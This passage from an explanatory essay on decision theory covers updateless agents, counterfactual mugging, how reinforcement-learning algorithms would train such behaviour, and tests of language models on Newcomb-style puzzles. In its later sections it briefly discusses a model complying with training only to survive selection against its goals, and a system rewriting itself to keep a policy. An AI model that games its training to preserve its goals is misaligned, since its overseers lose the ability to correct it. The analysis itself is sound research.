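where the reward, the constant c and the score f that the model gives each state all lie between 0 and 1. Say f is 0.6 for a good state and 0 for a bad one, and c is 0.8. If the act's average reward is 0.5, it must lead to the good state at least half the time. The agent can rely on this guarantee without knowing anything else about how the environment works. But the results must depend on the current step, state and act, and models with numbered steps normally let the agent start afresh after the last one, so that no mistake lasts.

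Regret bounds can also be too weak to be useful. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda (2023)* gives the example of an agent that earns nothing until it enters the right password. Wrong entries do no harm, but a password that takes only 20 bits to describe takes over 500,000 attempts to find on average. With two acts and 20 possible observations, there are 2^20 policies, so if a predictor rewards exactly one of them, the learner faces the same search. Useful bounds for updateless behaviour therefore require assumptions like Diffractor's, which let the agent judge one response without testing it in combination with all the others.

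### Mistakes that cannot be undone

No such assumption helps if one trial can be fatal. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes two environments. In one, choosing act A first leads permanently to a good state and choosing act B first leads permanently to a bad one. In the other, the effects are swapped. If the good state gives a reward of 1 per round and the bad state gives 0, an agent that chooses A with probability p has an expected regret over T rounds of (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second. One of these is at least T/2, so no agent can learn to do well in both. Even when an agent has a prior over such environments and only wants the best average result, approximating the best policy is NP-hard.

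An agent can still use its prior to decide what to risk. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a "perilous" environment with two acts. Act 1 gives a reward of 1. Act 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time it ends everything before the agent receives that reward. The first reward is weighted by one-half, and each later reward has half the weight of the one before. Always choosing act 1 is then worth 1, and always choosing act 2 is worth 2/3. Trying act 2 once and then returning to act 1 is worth 0.75, so even one trial lowers the agent's expected reward.

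Now suppose the agent doesn't know whether act 2 is dangerous. If it is harmless, always choosing it is worth 2. If the agent assigns probability q to its being dangerous, always choosing it is worth 2 − 4q/3, which is more than 1 when q is below 3/4. An agent with q at 70% takes the risk and may not survive to learn that it was wrong. An agent with q at 80% never tries act 2, so it never finds out whether the act was harmless. This applies to updateless and updateful agents alike, because neither can get the evidence it needs without taking the risk.

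Other agents can make ordinary acts irreversible by remembering them. The Omega that averages over its last 1,000 requests eventually forgets a refusal. If it instead never paid again after the first refusal, refusing once as an experiment would cost the agent $4,950 per visit from then on. An agent that doesn't know which Omega it faces can't safely find out by refusing.

An agent that permanently binds itself to a policy can no longer correct it. Often it doesn't need to bind itself. If others respond only to what it would do, it can follow the policy voluntarily, test alternatives in blocks, and change its mind if the policy turns out badly. An opponent who yields only to a visible commitment is harder to deal with. A driver in a commitment race takes a risk whether she commits or waits. If each outcome is permanent, she faces the choice between A and B again, and only her prior can guide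 her. If she will play many times and can survive a crash, she could commit for a fixed number of games, see how the others respond, and then decide whether to renew.

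## Trained policies: whether learning systems are already updateless

Diffractor and Kosoy design learners with predictors like Omega in mind. Engineers who train ordinary learning systems rarely consider such predictors, but the usual description of their goal already sounds updateless.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts in many episodes, each a separate run of a task, and a training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to increase the reward it earns. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) define the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over an episode. This expectation is an average over every course an episode can take, including those that a particular observation would rule out. The mix of training episodes serves as the prior, and the policy with the highest average is the best one ex ante.

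The slides also give a formula for the probability of an episode. It multiplies the probability of each act, given what the system observes, by the probability of each next state, given the current state and act. In this formula, a policy affects the world only through acts the system performs. But Omega's prize depends on an act the system would have performed, and some training algorithms can't account for this dependence.

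### Two slopes for one game

The following calculation is an illustration, not the result of an experiment. A system plays counterfactual mugging over and over, with a new coin in each episode and a reward equal to the money it wins or loses. Let t be the chance that it pays when asked. Omega knows t, and on heads it gives the system $10,000 with probability t. The average reward is

0.5 × 10,000t − 0.5 × 100t = 4,950t,

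which has a slope of +4,950.

One way to train the system is to search over whole parameter settings. The algorithm runs many episodes with t at 0.5 and many more with t at 0.6, gets average payoffs of about $2,475 and $2,970, and keeps the second setting. It repeats this comparison with new values of t until the system always pays.

Such a search is slow when a system has a great many parameters, so engineers often use policy gradients instead. After each episode, the algorithm makes the acts that the system took more likely if the reward was high and less likely if it was negative. Each act contributes the episode's reward times the slope of the logarithm of the act's probability, which for paying is 1/t. The system pays in a fraction t of the tails episodes, so these contribute on average

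0.5 × t × (−100) × 1/t = −50.

Refusing earns no reward, so it adds nothing to the estimate. In the heads episodes the system takes no act, so the algorithm has no act to credit with the $10,000. It estimates a slope of −50 and trains the system to refuse, although every step in that direction lowers the average reward. More episodes wouldn't correct the estimate, because the standard derivation has no term for the rate at which the expected prize rises with t, which is the missing 5,000.

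The result reverses if Omega makes its forecast by running the system inside the episode. On heads, Omega tells a simulated copy that the coin has landed tails, and the algorithm credits the copy's act like any other. The heads episodes then contribute 0.5 × t × 10,000 × 1/t = 5,000, the estimate becomes +4,950, and the system learns to pay. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* relies on a similar effect, but its agent has to believe that it may be the simulation. The trained system doesn't need that belief, because the algorithm credits the copy's act regardless. Policy gradients can also find the absent-minded driver's best plan, because both of his decisions fall within one trip and the algorithm credits them both.

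The definition of an episode can matter as much as the algorithm. Suppose Omega judges the system by its past acts. If one long episode contains many visits, a payment comes before the prizes it helps to win, so the algorithm can credit those prizes to the payment. If each visit is a separate episode, the estimate for paying is −50 again.

Even a search over whole settings depends on which episodes the engineers include. If they dropped the heads episodes, in which the system has nothing to do, the average reward would be −100t and the system would learn to refuse. Paying earns more on average than refusing only if heads makes up more than about 1% of the episodes. This is the earlier threshold for the prior probability of tails, except that here the engineers set the probability, and the system need not have beliefs about it.

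### Learners that put a value on each act

Another family of algorithms estimates how much reward each act will bring, given what the system has observed, and mostly picks the act with the highest estimate. After tails, paying brings −$100 and refusing brings nothing, whatever the system's policy is, so such a system learns to refuse, much as a follower of EDT would.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved that these learners can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, meaning one that uses only acts that are best given that very policy. The result assumes that the learner comes to pick the act with the highest estimate almost always, and that its estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the open box holds 5, and the predictor puts 10 in the closed box with probability a if the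 system takes one box with probability a. Taking one box then brings 10a on average and taking both brings 10a + 5. Always taking both boxes is therefore the only ratifiable policy, although it earns 5 and always taking one box would earn 10.

They note that the result changes if the predictor forecasts the individual act with a fixed accuracy, even when the system randomizes. The learner can then discover that one-boxing earns more. This doesn't help in counterfactual mugging, because once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 however accurate the forecast was.

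A learner that initially underestimates the value of refusing, and never tries it, may keep paying by accident. It would also keep paying a predictor who never gave anyone a prize.

Bell and colleagues give a more everyday example. A self-driving car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, and other drivers don't know which. On careful days it has fewer accidents and its trips take slightly longer, so it learns to be careful. Once many such cars are on the road, other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off. The car could not have learned this from its daily trials, because other drivers' expectations did not change with the style it picked.

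If the learner can't distinguish Omega's simulated requests from real ones, and training includes both, half the requests it receives are simulated. The average reward after paying is then $4,950, so a value-based learner pays too. In the table below, the first two rows give the slope the algorithm follows, and the last row gives the learner's value for paying minus its value for refusing.

| Training method | Only real requests count | Simulated requests count too |
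|---|---|---|
| Search over whole settings | +4,950, pays | +4,950, pays |
| Policy gradient | −50, refuses | +4,950, pays |
| Value of each act | −100, refuses | +4,950, pays |

An agent can also assign values to policies directly. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that does this in a small Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and up to $10 in the closed one. It takes only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy is above 55% and both boxes when it is below, which is the best policy in each case. But the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it is planning rather than learning.

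### Behaviour, reasoning and self-modification

Someone who calls a trained system updateless may be making any of three claims:

- The training process selects updateless behaviour.
- The trained system reasons updatelessly in situations that are new to it.
- It would keep doing so if it could change itself.

A trained system can behave updatelessly in this game without reasoning about anything. For example, training could fill a lookup table with the entry "pay" beside "tails".

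The evidence about which policies training selects is mostly mathematical. It implies that whether a learning system is updateless depends on the algorithm and on what happens inside an episode. Bell and colleagues support their theorems with simulations of value-based learners, but they leave policy gradients to later work. Published experiments that train a system on counterfactual mugging are hard to find.

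A system's behaviour in training is also weak evidence of how it reasons elsewhere. Demski and Garrabrant point out that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations. Training can score responses only to situations that come up during training, and in other situations the system's behaviour depends on how it generalizes. Suppose a system trained with Omega meets the trickster who looks at the coin first and mentions the game only after tails. The system hands over $100 if it has learned to pay whenever a predictor asks, but refuses if it evaluates policies by a sensible prior and can tell the trickster from Omega.

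### What language models have shown

Language models are the easiest trained systems to test on new puzzles, but their answers are hard to interpret because developers first train them to imitate human text. If a model answers that it would pay Omega, it may be imitating people who write about Omega, who often say they would.

Most tests so far concern Newcomb's problem and its relatives. The largest collection is DTBench, created by a team at Redwood Research. It has 407 questions with correct answers and another 130 about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes the benchmark's results. Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of its model Claude Opus 4.7 found that more capable models tended to favour EDT. However, some of the attitude questions are poor measures. In one, described in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an AI assistant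 notices that a program will train an agent towards CDT. Opus 4.7 answered all four times that the assistant need not warn the programmer. This counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could give it too.

An informal test from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, put Newcomb's problem to seven models, and all seven took one box. When the large prize fell from $1 million to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both, four others still took one box, and Qwen declined to answer. Switching does not necessarily show that a model favors CDT. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is now worth about $991 and taking both about $1,010, so UDT also recommends both unless the accuracy is above 99.95%. Grok calculated roughly these figures and still took one box. The test used only a few prompts, and its author warns that the wording may have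 influenced the answers.

The most careful of these experiments uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and sampled each decision ten times. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

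| Model | Response to rising similarity |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From always defecting at 0% to always cooperating by 60–80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defects |
| GPT-4o | Mixes throughout, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

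Many of the models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. How high it must be for cooperation to be better then depends on what they expect the other player to do otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 for a lone defector), cooperating is better above 50% if a player who doesn't match simply defects, as the models usually assumed, but only above 75% if that player does the opposite of what the model does. In their written reasoning, the models treated their own payoff as important throughout and mostly showed no concern for the players' total payoff.

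Some of the behaviour is harder to explain as calculation. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when they learned only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores. Several models cooperated less when the experimenters described differences between the players instead of similarities.

Neither this game nor Newcomb's problem with a closed box can show that a model is updateless, even if it calculates perfectly, because an updateful follower of EDT makes the same choices. A test of updatelessness has to give the model the information that would make an updateful agent change its mind. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* suggests Parfit's hitchhiker as a next step. In this puzzle, a driver rescues a stranded man only if he foresees that the man will pay him when they reach town, and the man, once safe in town, must decide whether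 to pay.

*Conditioning Predictive Models (2023)* proposes a version of counterfactual mugging for language models. The experimenter tells the model that training will select only models that answer a certain question against their own goals, then asks it that question. As it stands, this test would not isolate updatelessness. If the selection is still to come, an updateful model whose goals favor surviving it has an ordinary causal reason to comply. No published experiment seems to have tested a language model on counterfactual mugging itself.

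A useful experiment would change both the story and the stakes, since a model could otherwise repeat the familiar answer. If the prize is only $150 and the predictor is equally accurate about payers and refusers, paying $100 on tails is the better policy only when the accuracy exceeds about 83%. A model that evaluates policies by the prior should therefore pay a predictor with 90% accuracy and refuse one with 70%. An updateful model that assigns no probability to being in a simulation should refuse both.

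### Whether the behaviour would last

People have argued for the claim about self-modification, but apparently no one has tested it experimentally on trained systems. The argument that a CDT agent would rewrite itself and the tiling theorems both concern an agent that compares its possible future designs by expected utility. A system that has only learned a habit of paying may not make this comparison, and would then have no reason to protect the habit.

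A system's developers may also change it before it can change itself. Suppose a search over whole settings produces a system that pays 99% of the time, and its developers then continue training it with policy gradients that credit only real requests. The estimated slope is −50, so the system gradually learns to refuse. Each update appears to save money, but the average reward falls from about $4,900 per episode towards zero.
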